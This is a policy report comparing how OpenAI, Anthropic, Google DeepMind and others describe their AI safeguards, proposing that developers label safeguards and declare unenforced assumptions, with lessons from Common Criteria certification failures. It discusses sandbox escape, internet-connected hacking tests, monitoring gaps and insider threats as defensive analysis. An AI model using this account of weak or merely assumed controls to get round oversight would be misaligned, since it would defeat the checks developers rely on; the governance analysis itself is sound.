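The instruction for Critical capabilities is much firmer. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once these measures are specified, even if they are not yet in place, although a separate rule still requires adequate safeguards during development. The halt also depends on people to order it. Employees can report suspected violations, which OpenAI promises to investigate, so the halt is a monitored control at best.

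OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it did not. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way and that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under the existing framework. The announcement includes a section on the safeguards required at that level. OpenAI had apparently not published the rewritten framework by early December.

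Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported OpenAI's explanation that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. OpenAI had in fact changed a lot in the 2025 version, including which risks it tracked. But that version was still about models that mostly lacked the dangerous capabilities, and it stated that OpenAI had no Critical models.

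OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a compliance framework. When publishing it, OpenAI (2026) said the earlier Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation". In the newer framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safety mitigations, tailored to each model "as appropriate", and lists security measures, which it calls non-exhaustive. These cover the protection of unreleased weights, access to model parameters, insider threats, and checks on whether the security works.

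This list is more concrete than most of the Preparedness Framework. It includes encryption, approval by several people and limits on how fast anyone can access the parameters, all of which are probably enforced controls. Logging and monitoring for unusual activity are monitored controls. The entry on insiders combines three kinds of protection: screening and training staff, monitoring for anomalies, and running models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. The sandbox can block an action and the monitoring can reveal one, but screening and training only make it more likely that employees are trustworthy. A Common Criteria document would list their trustworthiness as an assumption and the training as an objective that supports it, whereas OpenAI lists the training without stating the assumption.

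One sentence in the compliance framework is the closest either OpenAI framework comes to a declaration of assumptions. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risks, it documents its justification, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". To write down these conditions, staff have to work out what the justification depends on. A justification might fail, for example, if users found a reliable jailbreak or the model gained access to new tools. The main weakness for outside readers is that OpenAI doesn't specifically promise to publish the conditions.

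OpenAI has described some of its strongest safeguards outside both frameworks. Its November page, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers the automatic pause and the halt system. OpenAI arranged that page by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Someone who read only the frameworks would miss several enforced controls and might underrate the company's safeguards.

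The September guidelines on safety cases are more openly aspirational. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It wanted this documentation to eventually become a full safety case, but acknowledged that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to match because each new level of capability brings new complexity. It was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

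### Twelve statements sorted by kind

The statements below come from both companies' documents. They show the range of wording but not how common each kind of statement is. This report classifies OpenAI's "potential claims" as if OpenAI had made them about a real deployment.

| Document | Statement | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy | "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" | Enforced | A classifier can block an answer, on the traffic it covers |
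| OpenAI, governance framework | "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" | Enforced | The sandbox limits outgoing connections, but "by default" allows exceptions |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "can’t take actions that cause harm because it lacks access to output channels" | Enforced | Permissions and system design would stop the action |
| Anthropic, policy | "threat intelligence for continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks" | Monitored | Staff look for jailbreaks and then respond |
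| OpenAI, governance framework | "Internal monitoring for anomalous activity is used for early identification of potential risks" | Monitored | The monitoring finds a problem without necessarily blocking it |
| OpenAI, governance framework | "provisioning of access may be monitored and logged" | Monitored, if it happens | "May" leaves open whether anyone is watching |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "halt further development" | Monitored | People must order the halt, and employees can report a breach |
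| Anthropic, policy | "Achieve an 'eyes on everything' state for our internal AI development" | Aspirational | The monitoring is incomplete |
| OpenAI, September guidelines | "an aspirational north star we are building towards" | Aspirational | OpenAI doesn't yet have safety cases of the standard it wants |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level" | Aspirational | It was a plan, and Astra became Critical first |
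| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "are not going to use it in a way that presents an associated risk" | Unenforced assumption | OpenAI can choose the users, but this claim relies on their good behaviour |
| Anthropic, policy change log | "excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Unenforced assumption | The safety claim relies on these insiders not adding much risk |

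Some of these classifications are debatable. If OpenAI monitors its trusted users, that monitoring supports the claim about their behaviour. Anthropic may have controls that would stop some sophisticated insiders, even though its standard doesn't require such controls. Outsiders have to guess from individual word choices, but the developers could settle most of these questions in a few words.

The table also contains few unenforced assumptions because it can only include sentences that someone wrote. The first row's quotation omits the assumption that classifiers run on all relevant traffic, and the second row's omits the assumption that a model can't break out of its sandbox. Labels on existing sentences would leave both out, so a developer would also need to list the conditions each enforced control depends on.

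### Google DeepMind and the other developers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published frameworks of twelve companies. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance.

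A researcher scored each company on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm commitments scored higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". One researcher made the first assessment in three areas and another in governance, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. This produced 780 scores, each with quotations and reasons.

| Company | Treatment (safeguards) | Governance | Identification | Analysis | Overall |
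|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | 49% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 38% | 35% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 28% | 25% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 12% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Amazon | 23% | 21% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| Meta | 20% | 15% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| xAI | 5% | 16% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 21% | 20% | 16% | 17% | 18% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately compared a young field with industries that have had decades to develop their practices. They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion. A company with the median score could therefore triple it by adopting commitments that other developers have already published.

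Stelling and colleagues found three kinds of vagueness in what companies say about safeguards. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including pauses in development. Companies also tended to promise to develop mitigations instead of specifying them in advance, and for loss of control they typically described open research directions. The last two are aspirational measures, though they aren't labelled that way. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical when the science is uncertain, but conclude that it leaves outsiders struggling to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its commitments.

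This scoring measures something different from the four kinds. A company could gain points by changing "we may monitor internal use" to "we will monitor internal use", without building anything. The change would still be worthwhile, because outsiders could hold the company to the commitment. But a high score for treatment doesn't show how much of the protection consists of barriers, monitoring or plans.

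The scores also apply only to what companies wrote in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that a company may do more than it discloses or fail to do what it promised. They also note that they assessed whether a process was present, not how good it was. Scoring involved judgment, and SaferAI had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework.

Google DeepMind's framework did best in treatment, where it scored 27%, above the median, and worst in governance. It was the only one of the twelve to cover all four suggested categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and machine learning research. It also divided the risk of losing control of a model more finely than most, listing instrumental reasoning (roughly, working out which steps would serve a goal) as a separate concern.

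The framework's wording was less specific than its coverage. Stelling and colleagues quote "may be updated if deemed necessary" as an example of Google DeepMind's heavier use of discretionary phrases. This phrase doesn't fit any of the four kinds because it doesn't identify a mechanism, a monitor, a goal, or even who decides what is necessary. To label it, Google DeepMind would have to add some of this information or admit that it hadn't decided yet.

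Wording also explains why Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which rates developers on a wider range of safety work, had given Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference between the two assessments to their own focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after deployment. It also had concrete threat scenarios, such as a model compromising a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. Readers can test a safeguard against such a scenario, although the scenario doesn't show what upholds the safeguard.

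Microsoft had the third-highest treatment score of the twelve, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, but tied for the lowest score on identifying risks. Amazon was close to the median in most areas. Its framework suggested that red-teaming might uncover new kinds of risk, but no company committed to a process for finding them. This is a serious gap for anyone listing assumptions, because a developer's claim to have considered all the important threats is itself an assumption.

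xAI's 5% for treatment was the lowest of all. Its draft framework had included specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, left them out. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded the thresholds in the draft. xAI had also released the model without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. That commitment was a promise with no mechanism behind it, and firmer wording would probably not have changed much.

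The study scored frameworks from 2025, and its score for Anthropic is already out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the February 2026 rewrite replaced. They chose the policy over Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, because the policy was more comprehensive. The rewrite removed the lists of controls required for future capability levels and added Risk Reports with more detail about current ones, so it is hard to guess how the overall score would change. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has not changed since the study, but the company's models and safeguards have changed considerably.

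## The case for declaring unenforced assumptions

Readers can't judge a safety claim unless they know the conditions it depends on. Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) that a system's hazards lie in its surroundings, so it only makes sense to call the system safe in a particular setting. This is a basic principle in their field, the engineering of critical systems such as aircraft flight controls. The US aviation regulator, for example, certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane.

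Aviation also gives some idea of where safety claims go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby trace failures in modern aircraft systems to safety requirements that didn't deal with some hazard, and report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to build a system to its safety requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the hazard was a fault in a single sensor. People can rely on a condition like "one sensor is reliable enough" without ever writing it down. Writing it down might have led someone to question it, although engineers in a hurry could also have written it down and moved on.

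### What safety-case authors ask for

Researchers who want AI developers to write safety cases already expect them to state their assumptions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope must specify the conditions under which the argument is valid, such as how people will use the system and how well its safeguards work.

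They illustrate this with a hypothetical AI model that anyone with a free account can use. Its developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and leaves a margin for later improvements. The margin covers a year of better prompting and better tools around the model, plus a limited amount of extra training. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case. Stating the assumption this way is useful because readers know when to stop relying on the argument.

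A safety case covers one system, whereas a safety framework covers all of a developer's frontier models. Buhl and colleagues argue that writing safety cases would force developers to state assumptions that their frameworks leave implicit. Their main example is the assumption that a model below the capability thresholds doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. Any framework that requires stronger safeguards only above a threshold relies on this assumption, so it would be a good first entry on most developers' lists of unenforced assumptions.

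Bloomfield and Rushby favour a more sceptical method called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers attach doubts, or "defeaters", to any part of a safety argument. A defeater might be "the partner's machines may be online". The developer has to refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk before finishing the case. The defeaters stay on file, so a later evaluator can see which doubts the developer has already considered. In these terms, a known unenforced assumption is a doubt that the developer has accepted without refuting. A declaration would list those doubts for readers.

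Nobody appears to have published a proposal for exactly this combination of labels on safeguards and a list of unenforced assumptions. The closest is one of the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used to score twelve developers' frameworks. The criterion is whether a developer has "clearly outlined" the assumptions essential to its assurance processes, which are its measures against losing control of a model. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for acknowledging that these measures depend on assumptions about things such as a model's propensities, although it didn't set out the assumptions behind any specific measure. The criterion makes up less than 1% of the overall score and doesn't apply to security or to safeguards against misuse.

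### Giving each assumption an owner

A developer that has written down an assumption can put someone in charge of it, decide how to test it and plan what to do if it fails, none of which is possible for an assumption that nobody has noticed.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases for leaving out this sort of work and concentrating too much on whether a model passes its tests at deployment. In aerospace, an engine is safe to use because engineers reduced its hazards throughout development, and testing is only one part of that. A proper safety case starts early in development and continues until the developer retires the system.

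Feakins and colleagues describe two tools that would suit a list of assumptions. A hazard log records the hazards that an organisation has to deal with and can link to a system for assigning the work. A "risk owner" decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Feakins and colleagues don't propose a list of assumptions themselves, but an assumption that a developer can't enforce is much like a remaining risk, so somebody should have to decide that it's acceptable.

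Few developers seem to have reached this point. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether each framework named an owner for every key risk. Microsoft scored 75%, but the median was 10%, and four companies, including Google DeepMind, scored 0%.

There is little evidence that written safety arguments prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical research on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the organisation already wanted to do. The same could happen to a list of assumptions. Giving each check an owner and a date should make this less likely, because an outsider can at least ask the owner about an overdue check.

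### What the EU Code already requires

The European Union already asks developers for something close to a list of assumptions. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which covers the most advanced models, agree to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report for each such model they put on the market.

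Measure 7.2 of the chapter requires the report to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must also give the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification "would no longer hold".

OpenAI's promise to document such conditions follows this clause almost word for word, with "may" in place of "would". This is almost certainly deliberate, since OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the framework that the Code calls for. The most explicit provision for assumptions in either of OpenAI's frameworks therefore seems to come from a regulator's template. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants more such provisions, because it suggests that developers will adopt the wording when regulators ask for it.

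Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, if one of these conditions comes true, that is a reason to update the report "within a reasonable amount of time". The developer must give the update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, without redactions unless national security law requires them. Even if none of the conditions comes true, a developer generally has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

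The Code also offers a partial precedent for labels. In the Model Report, developers describe the safeguards they have implemented separately from any new ones they intend to add for future versions. This prevents a regulator from mistaking a plan for existing protection. But for the framework itself, the Code asks for a general description of "implemented and planned" measures and does not require developers to say which are which.

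Public readers need the distinction at least as much. Suppose a framework lists a filter, a monitoring system and complete logging of internal AI use, but the logging is still only a goal. A reader will count three safeguards when there are two, and may conclude that the developer could tolerate one of them failing. A one-word label on the logging would prevent this mistake.

A voluntary declaration could add to the Code in several ways:

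- **Publication.** The AI Office sees the conditions, but the public may not. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, includes the rule on publication. Developers have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the summary of a Model Report needs only high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. It can leave the conditions out.
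- **Individual checks.** The Code makes executives responsible for managing risks and lets them delegate parts of the job. It doesn't require an owner, a test or a date for each condition.
- **Earlier coverage.** The first Model Report is due when a model goes on the market. Developers may have run dangerous tests on the model for months by then, and although the Code expects them to assess risks throughout development, nobody may have written down what those tests took for granted.

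### The same statement, declared twice

The table below contains two invented entries for the statement "test environments have no internet access". In both, a developer tests a model's hacking ability, but an outside partner runs the test machines in the first, while the developer controls the network in the second.

| Field | As an unenforced assumption | As an enforced control |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Test environments have no internet access | Test environments have no internet access |
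| Kind | Unenforced assumption | Enforced control |
| Mechanism | The developer has none, and relies on the partner's network settings | A firewall blocks outgoing connections, and a separate system stops the test if one gets through |
| Claim that fails without it | Running these tests doesn't endanger anyone outside | Running these tests doesn't endanger anyone outside |
| Owner | Head of cyber evaluations | Head of infrastructure security |
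| How checked | The partner confirms its settings in writing | A script inside the environment tries to reach an outside server |
| How often | Once, at the start of the contract | Before every test |
| Last check | 12 January 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
| Response to failure | Staff suspend the partner's tests, search old transcripts for outside contact and warn anyone affected | The system stops the test at once, then staff do the same search and send any warnings |
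| Still taken for granted | The partner is right, and nobody has changed the settings since | The firewall and the automatic stop have no flaw that the model can exploit |

The statement is identical in both columns, and in most frameworks it is all that a reader would get.

A reader in early December learns from the first entry that nobody has checked the condition for nearly eleven months, and that the January check was only a written assurance. If the partner changed a setting in February, every test since then could have been online. The planned response is reasonable, but nothing in the entry would trigger it. The obvious question is why the developer doesn't run the connection script on the partner's machines, which would probably take a few minutes.

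From the second entry, the reader knows that something should block a connection and that the developer tested it recently, so it makes more sense to ask how hard the firewall is to defeat and whether any outsider has tried. The last row gives the assumption this control depends on, which would need its own entry.

The first entry resembles the arrangement behind Anthropic's incidents. Nobody at either company had confirmed that the machines were offline, so an honest entry would have had an easily noticed blank under "last check". It's less certain that anyone would have written the entry, since both companies thought they understood the arrangement. But Anthropic had already told the models in its prompts that the machines were offline, so a rule requiring an entry for every factual claim about a test environment could have caught the assumption.

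### Which assumptions belong on the list

One objection is that assumptions are endless. The tests also depend on the building not catching fire, the processors doing arithmetic correctly and the partner being a real company. A complete list would be useless, and nobody would maintain it.

A developer can shorten the list by including only assumptions whose failure would overturn the conclusion. To test an assumption behind a safety claim, the developer can suppose that it is false and that the claim's other assumptions are true. If the argument no longer supports the claim, the assumption goes on the list.

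Military planners have used a similar rule for decades. In *Assumption-based planning*, Dewar (1993) developed the method at the research organisation RAND for the US Army. According to an online summary, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, an assumption is important if its negation would significantly change the plan. Dewar later called such assumptions "load-bearing". RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) says that unwelcome surprises often come from an assumption that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

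Here is how the rule works for the claim that hacking tests don't endanger anyone outside:

| Assumption | What happens if only this one is false | Does it go on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| The machines have no internet access | The model can attack real systems | Yes |
| The model can't break out of the isolation software | The model may reach real systems | Yes |
| The electricity stays on | The test stops | No |
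| Staff file the transcripts correctly | Later analysis is harder, but outsiders are no less safe | No |
| Fictional targets don't share a name with real companies | Nothing, as long as the machines are offline | No |
| The processors work correctly | The isolation might fail | Yes |

The rule works well for the first four answers, but the fifth is a problem. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target's web domain matched a real company's, and the machines were online. Each failure made the other worse, but a developer that considers them one at a time will leave the domain name off the list.

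Backup safeguards create a more serious version of the same problem. Suppose two firewalls each block every connection. If either one fails, the other still protects everyone, so neither goes on the list under the rule, and the developer declares nothing about the protection that matters most. The developer should therefore also look for combinations of failures that would overturn the claim, and list the smallest ones. Here the entry would be "at least one of the two firewalls works". The developer should also ask whether a single mistake could disable both. If the same partner configures both, the claim depends on that partner, and that dependence should have its own entry.

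The processors raise the opposite problem. Their failure could invalidate almost any claim about software, so the rule would put them on every list. Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* handles this with a second filter. Planners keep the load-bearing assumptions that are also vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them false during the plan's timeframe. For each one, planners identify signposts (warning signs that the assumption is failing), shaping actions (which help keep it true) and hedging actions (which prepare for its failure). The worked entry covers most of this, since a regular check can act as a signpost and the response to failure is a hedge.

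The second filter makes the list manageable, but it's also the step a developer is most likely to get wrong. Before July 2026, Anthropic might well have decided that its partner's network settings weren't vulnerable. A developer should therefore have to give a reason before it drops a load-bearing assumption. A good reason would be that millions of these processors run correctly every day. Saying "our partner handles this" mainly shows that nobody at the company has checked.

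Lists made this way needn't be very long. The Common Criteria profile for network devices has at most twelve assumptions for any device. An AI developer makes more kinds of safety claim than a router manufacturer, so it would probably need several lists of about that length, with some shared entries.

The rule also requires a definite conclusion. Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical developer claims that the yearly chance of its model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million. That number is very hard to establish, but staff can test each assumption against it. OpenAI's standard, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, is much harder to test against. If an assumption failed and the risk doubled, two careful people could disagree about whether the safeguards were still sufficient, and so about whether the assumption belonged on the list.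 OpenAI's staff already have to choose measures and scores for each safeguard, so OpenAI could solve this by listing the assumptions whose failure would bring a safeguard below its required score.

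## The case against, from the record of Common Criteria

Critics of Common Criteria argue that a list of assumptions lets vendors exclude the threats their products can't handle. A vendor assumes that no attacker can reach the product, a laboratory confirms that the product is secure under that assumption, and the vendor advertises the certificate to customers whose networks are exposed to attackers. This can happen without anyone lying. An AI developer could do much the same by declaring that its employees are loyal and its test machines are offline. Its framework would then look more rigorous without making anyone safer.

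Laboratories have evaluated products under Common Criteria since about 2000, which provides plenty of evidence for judging the proposal to declare assumptions. Much of that evidence reflects poorly on Common Criteria, but many of the failures had little to do with assumptions.

### Windows 2000 and its friendly users

In October 2002, Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4, the fourth of seven assurance levels. The headline of Microsoft's press release, reproduced in a mailing-list post (Miller 2002, *Re*), advertised the "Highest Level of Security Evaluation for the Broadest Set of Real-World Scenarios". According to Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation*, the certificate covered three editions of the system, each with Service Pack 3 and one specific patch.

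The laboratory had evaluated Windows against a template called the Controlled Access Protection Profile. The profile was designed for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection from accidental or casual attempts to breach security. It stated that it was not meant for determined attacks by hostile and well-funded attackers, and that it did not fully address malicious developers or administrators.

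Jonathan Shapiro, who researched operating system security at Johns Hopkins University, put this in plainer English in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*: "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail", and don't install software unless you trust its developer completely. He thought the last condition probably ruled out a word processor, because Microsoft had accidentally shipped CDs with viruses on them several times.

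Shapiro's main point was that an assurance level only measures confidence that a product meets its requirements, so it is useless to someone who doesn't know what those requirements are. A vendor could get an EAL4 rating for software that very reliably paints the screen red, even if the customer needs software that always paints it black. Similarly, the Windows evaluation gave customers good reason to believe that the system met its requirements, but Shapiro considered those requirements inadequate.

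He also claimed that an EAL4 evaluator doesn't have to examine the software at all. This was probably an exaggeration, because a later evaluation at EAL2, two levels lower, included independent testing and a vulnerability analysis, according to SERTIT (2018), Norway's certification authority.

Shapiro accepted that this was the most complete operating system profile available as a standard, so Microsoft hadn't passed over a tougher one to get an easy certificate. Shapiro also accepted that commercial Unix-based systems such as Linux did no better. The profile's wording was also confusing, since another passage described an environment with a "moderate" level of risk. When a reader pointed this out, Shapiro (2002) replied in *Windows 2000 declared secure* that the Common Criteria community was afraid of making assurance look impossibly difficult and had drifted into "grade inflation".

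Defenders of the standard blamed its readers. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, agreed that Shapiro had the general idea but complained that people often overstate what an assurance level implies about security. That complaint is accurate, but Microsoft's headline encouraged the overstatement.

This case fits the critics' thesis well, except that Shapiro could write his critique only because the profile, a public document, stated the assumption. That did little for anyone who saw only the headline. If an AI developer announces that its hacking tests are safe and puts the conditions in an appendix, most people will likewise see only the announcement. The assumptions that the claim depends on need to appear beside it wherever the developer makes it.

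### A camera that no attacker can reach

Microsoft used somebody else's template, but in 2018 Hikvision obtained a certificate for two series of network cameras without following any Protection Profile, so it could write its own assumptions. SERTIT, which issued the certificate, described the cameras' environment as a local network "totally isolated" from other networks, including the internet. Hikvision assumed that its users were trustworthy and that attackers "have no chance to connect any malicious devices" to the network.

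The matching objective for the environment should have given the customer something to work towards, but it repeated the assumption word for word. The customer could read that attackers had no chance of connecting a device, but not how to ensure this.

The assumption also fits oddly with the threats the camera was supposed to counter. One was an attacker who intercepts video on its way to the recorder and alters it. That is hard to do without access to the network, and the assumptions had already excluded nearly everyone who might try.

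Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, cite this certificate as an example of how vendors may limit an evaluation's scope instead of fixing their products. They infer that the laboratory probably didn't test the network interface. That inference may go too far, because the certificate's requirements included a protected connection for managing the camera. Still, a network camera offers little security if it is secure only on a network without attackers. Hikvision announced simply that it had received Common Criteria certification.

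Vendors can also avoid fixing a flaw by narrowing the scope of the evaluation. The US Government Accountability Office's *Information Assurance* (2006) found that under the American scheme, if a laboratory discovered a flaw in a security feature, the vendor could withdraw that feature from the evaluation. The vendor only had to fix flaws in the features that remained.

This can continue after certification. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates that vendors issued for certified products with newly disclosed vulnerabilities. Several vendors argued that the vulnerability was outside the scope of the evaluation, and gave their reasons in a report the public can't see. One vendor changed its guidance to keep a vulnerable feature disabled. The feature apparently remained in the product and customers became responsible for avoiding it, which is almost exactly the purpose critics attribute to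 assumptions.

### The PIN terminals that failed their own profile

British shops in 2008 took card payments on PIN entry devices, small terminals where customers inserted a card and typed its PIN. For *Thinking inside the box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson bought two of the most widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for under $20 each. Both had alarms to detect someone opening the case, and the Ingenico also had a sensor mesh to detect drilling.

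The line between the terminal and the card carried the PIN and the card details unencrypted, and neither the alarms nor the mesh protected it. The researchers tapped this line in the Ingenico with a bent paperclip, pushed through a hole inside a compartment that any user could open. For the Dione, they drilled a 0.8 mm hole in the back and inserted a needle. The data was enough to make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash abroad. The researchers repeated the paperclip attack in a London shop for a BBC programme and obtained a journalist's PIN, with permission from the journalist and the shop's owner.

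Visa had approved both terminals. Its rules let a terminal qualify in any of four ways, such as by making it cost more than $25,000 to insert a PIN-stealing bug. APACS, the UK banks' trade association, had also approved the Ingenico after what it called a Common Criteria evaluation, whose Protection Profile required the terminal to resist devices that tap the PIN. Neither Visa's requirements nor the profile excluded this threat by assumption. The evaluators passed both terminals even though neither met Visa's requirements and the Ingenico also failed the profile.

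It was surprisingly difficult to find out who was responsible:

| Organisation | Role | Response |
|---|---|---|
| GCHQ | UK government agency that certifies products | The Ingenico was "evaluated" but never "certified", so GCHQ didn't oversee it |
| APACS | Approved the Ingenico | Refused to name the laboratory or its country, denied that the evaluation was defective, and kept the terminal in use |
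| Verifone | Owner of the Dione brand | Referred the researchers to APACS, Visa and GCHQ |
| Visa | Approved both terminals | No reply |
| Ingenico | Made the i3300 | No reply to the researchers' questions |

APACS also argued that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods. GCHQ said that it would object if a vendor falsely called a product "certified", but that anyone could call a product "evaluated". Few shoppers would know the difference. Drimer and colleagues report that banking experts in a court case had relied on a terminal being "certified", and that banks routinely accused customers who reported fraud of negligence or even complicity.

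Unstated assumptions did play a part in this failure. Drimer and colleagues doubt that any cheap, compact terminal could protect the line to the card, and argue that the profile should never have included the assumption that one could. The banks had a financial reason to believe it, because cards that could encrypt the PIN would have cost perhaps $1 more each, across 70 million accounts. *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, the online summary by Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, adds that the banks seemed to assume merchants were honest, even though merchants and their staff can handle the terminals freely.

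Drimer and colleagues are some of the harshest critics of Common Criteria, yet their remedy was for designers to declare more of their assumptions, and more clearly. An industry insider had told them that designers of a similar product met or exceeded best practice for each module, but that nobody explained how the modules fitted together. The researchers therefore wanted a short document setting out what each protected part assumes about its surroundings and possible attackers, and what it guarantees to the parts inside it. For systems that the public has to rely on, this document would be public.

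### Who pays the laboratory

Ross Anderson, one of the three researchers, had already described several clearly mistaken evaluations from the 1990s in a textbook. The 2008 paper sets out his account of why they happen:

1. The vendor chooses the laboratory and pays it. It will naturally prefer one that is cheap and gives its product an easy ride.
2. Laboratories compete for this work, so strict ones lose business to lenient ones. The same applies when a vendor pays a laboratory to evaluate a new Protection Profile.
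3. National agencies license the laboratories and could remove the bad ones. However, they appear never to have done so, because it would damage confidence in the whole scheme and might send work abroad.
4. Demand for evaluations is highest where one organisation runs a system and others pay for its failures. That organisation may want the certificate mainly as proof that it took reasonable care.

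The first step describes the American scheme accurately. GAO found that vendors could choose any of ten accredited laboratories and negotiate the price. An accreditation programme reviewed each laboratory annually, but it checked competence and didn't guarantee performance. The rest of the account is plausible and fits the PIN terminals well. However, Drimer and colleagues support it with cases and don't measure whether lenient laboratories win more work.

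GCHQ replied that a certification body is directly involved in maintaining the quality of each evaluation it certifies, and that this counters any race to the bottom. Drimer and colleagues thought their results contradicted this. But no certification body had supervised the evaluation of the Ingenico, so its failure is weak evidence of how well supervision works. Researchers later found flaws in smartcard chips that had full certificates, which is better evidence against GCHQ's reply.

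### Slow paperwork

A vendor can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on an evaluation and get the certificate after its customers have moved on to a newer version. Of 18 US agencies that told GAO about buying evaluated products, ten found that the products on the approved list weren't the latest versions, and seven needed products that weren't on the list. Vendors spent about six months on average preparing documents before testing could start. The scheme had also lost about ten of the staff who check the laboratories' work, and replacements needed one to two years of training.

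A Cisco director said in FCW's *GAO* (2006) that certification should take no more than six months but commonly took 10 to 18, by which time a product could be obsolete. The head of a testing laboratory at atsec replied that it could take two to four weeks if the laboratory worked alongside the developers. atsec sells evaluations, so that estimate was presumably close to the best case.

GAO's most serious finding was that the scheme had never measured its effectiveness. Laboratories knew which flaws they had found and which the vendors had fixed, but nondisclosure agreements made it hard for the scheme to collect that data.

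### Flaws inside the evaluated product

The sec-certs project has since done some of the measuring from outside. Janovsky and colleagues built a tool that collects Common Criteria certificates and matches the products to the US National Vulnerability Database. Of 5,356 certificates, 362 (about 7%) were for products with at least one known vulnerability. But the tool could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database, and just over half of those were for products with a known vulnerability. The true proportion is probably between these figures, since a product is more likely to be in the database if someone has found a flaw in it.

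About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The common types, led by buffer overflows, were similar to those in open-source software. Products with higher assurance levels had about as many vulnerabilities as others (a correlation of −0.02, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), but their vulnerabilities tended to be somewhat less severe (−0.28). Stricter evaluations may catch the worst mistakes, or the vendors who pay for them may have been more careful to begin with.

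The study has no comparison group of uncertified products, so it can't show whether certification helps. It also counts vulnerabilities anywhere in the product, including parts the vendor left outside the boundary, so it doesn't measure how often a bad assumption was to blame.

In some prominent cases, assumptions clearly weren't the main problem. In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how a software library from the chip maker Infineon generated encryption keys. It let an attacker work out some private keys from the matching public ones. The library was in chips that laboratories had evaluated and national authorities had certified. A customer could have met every objective for the environment and still had weak keys.

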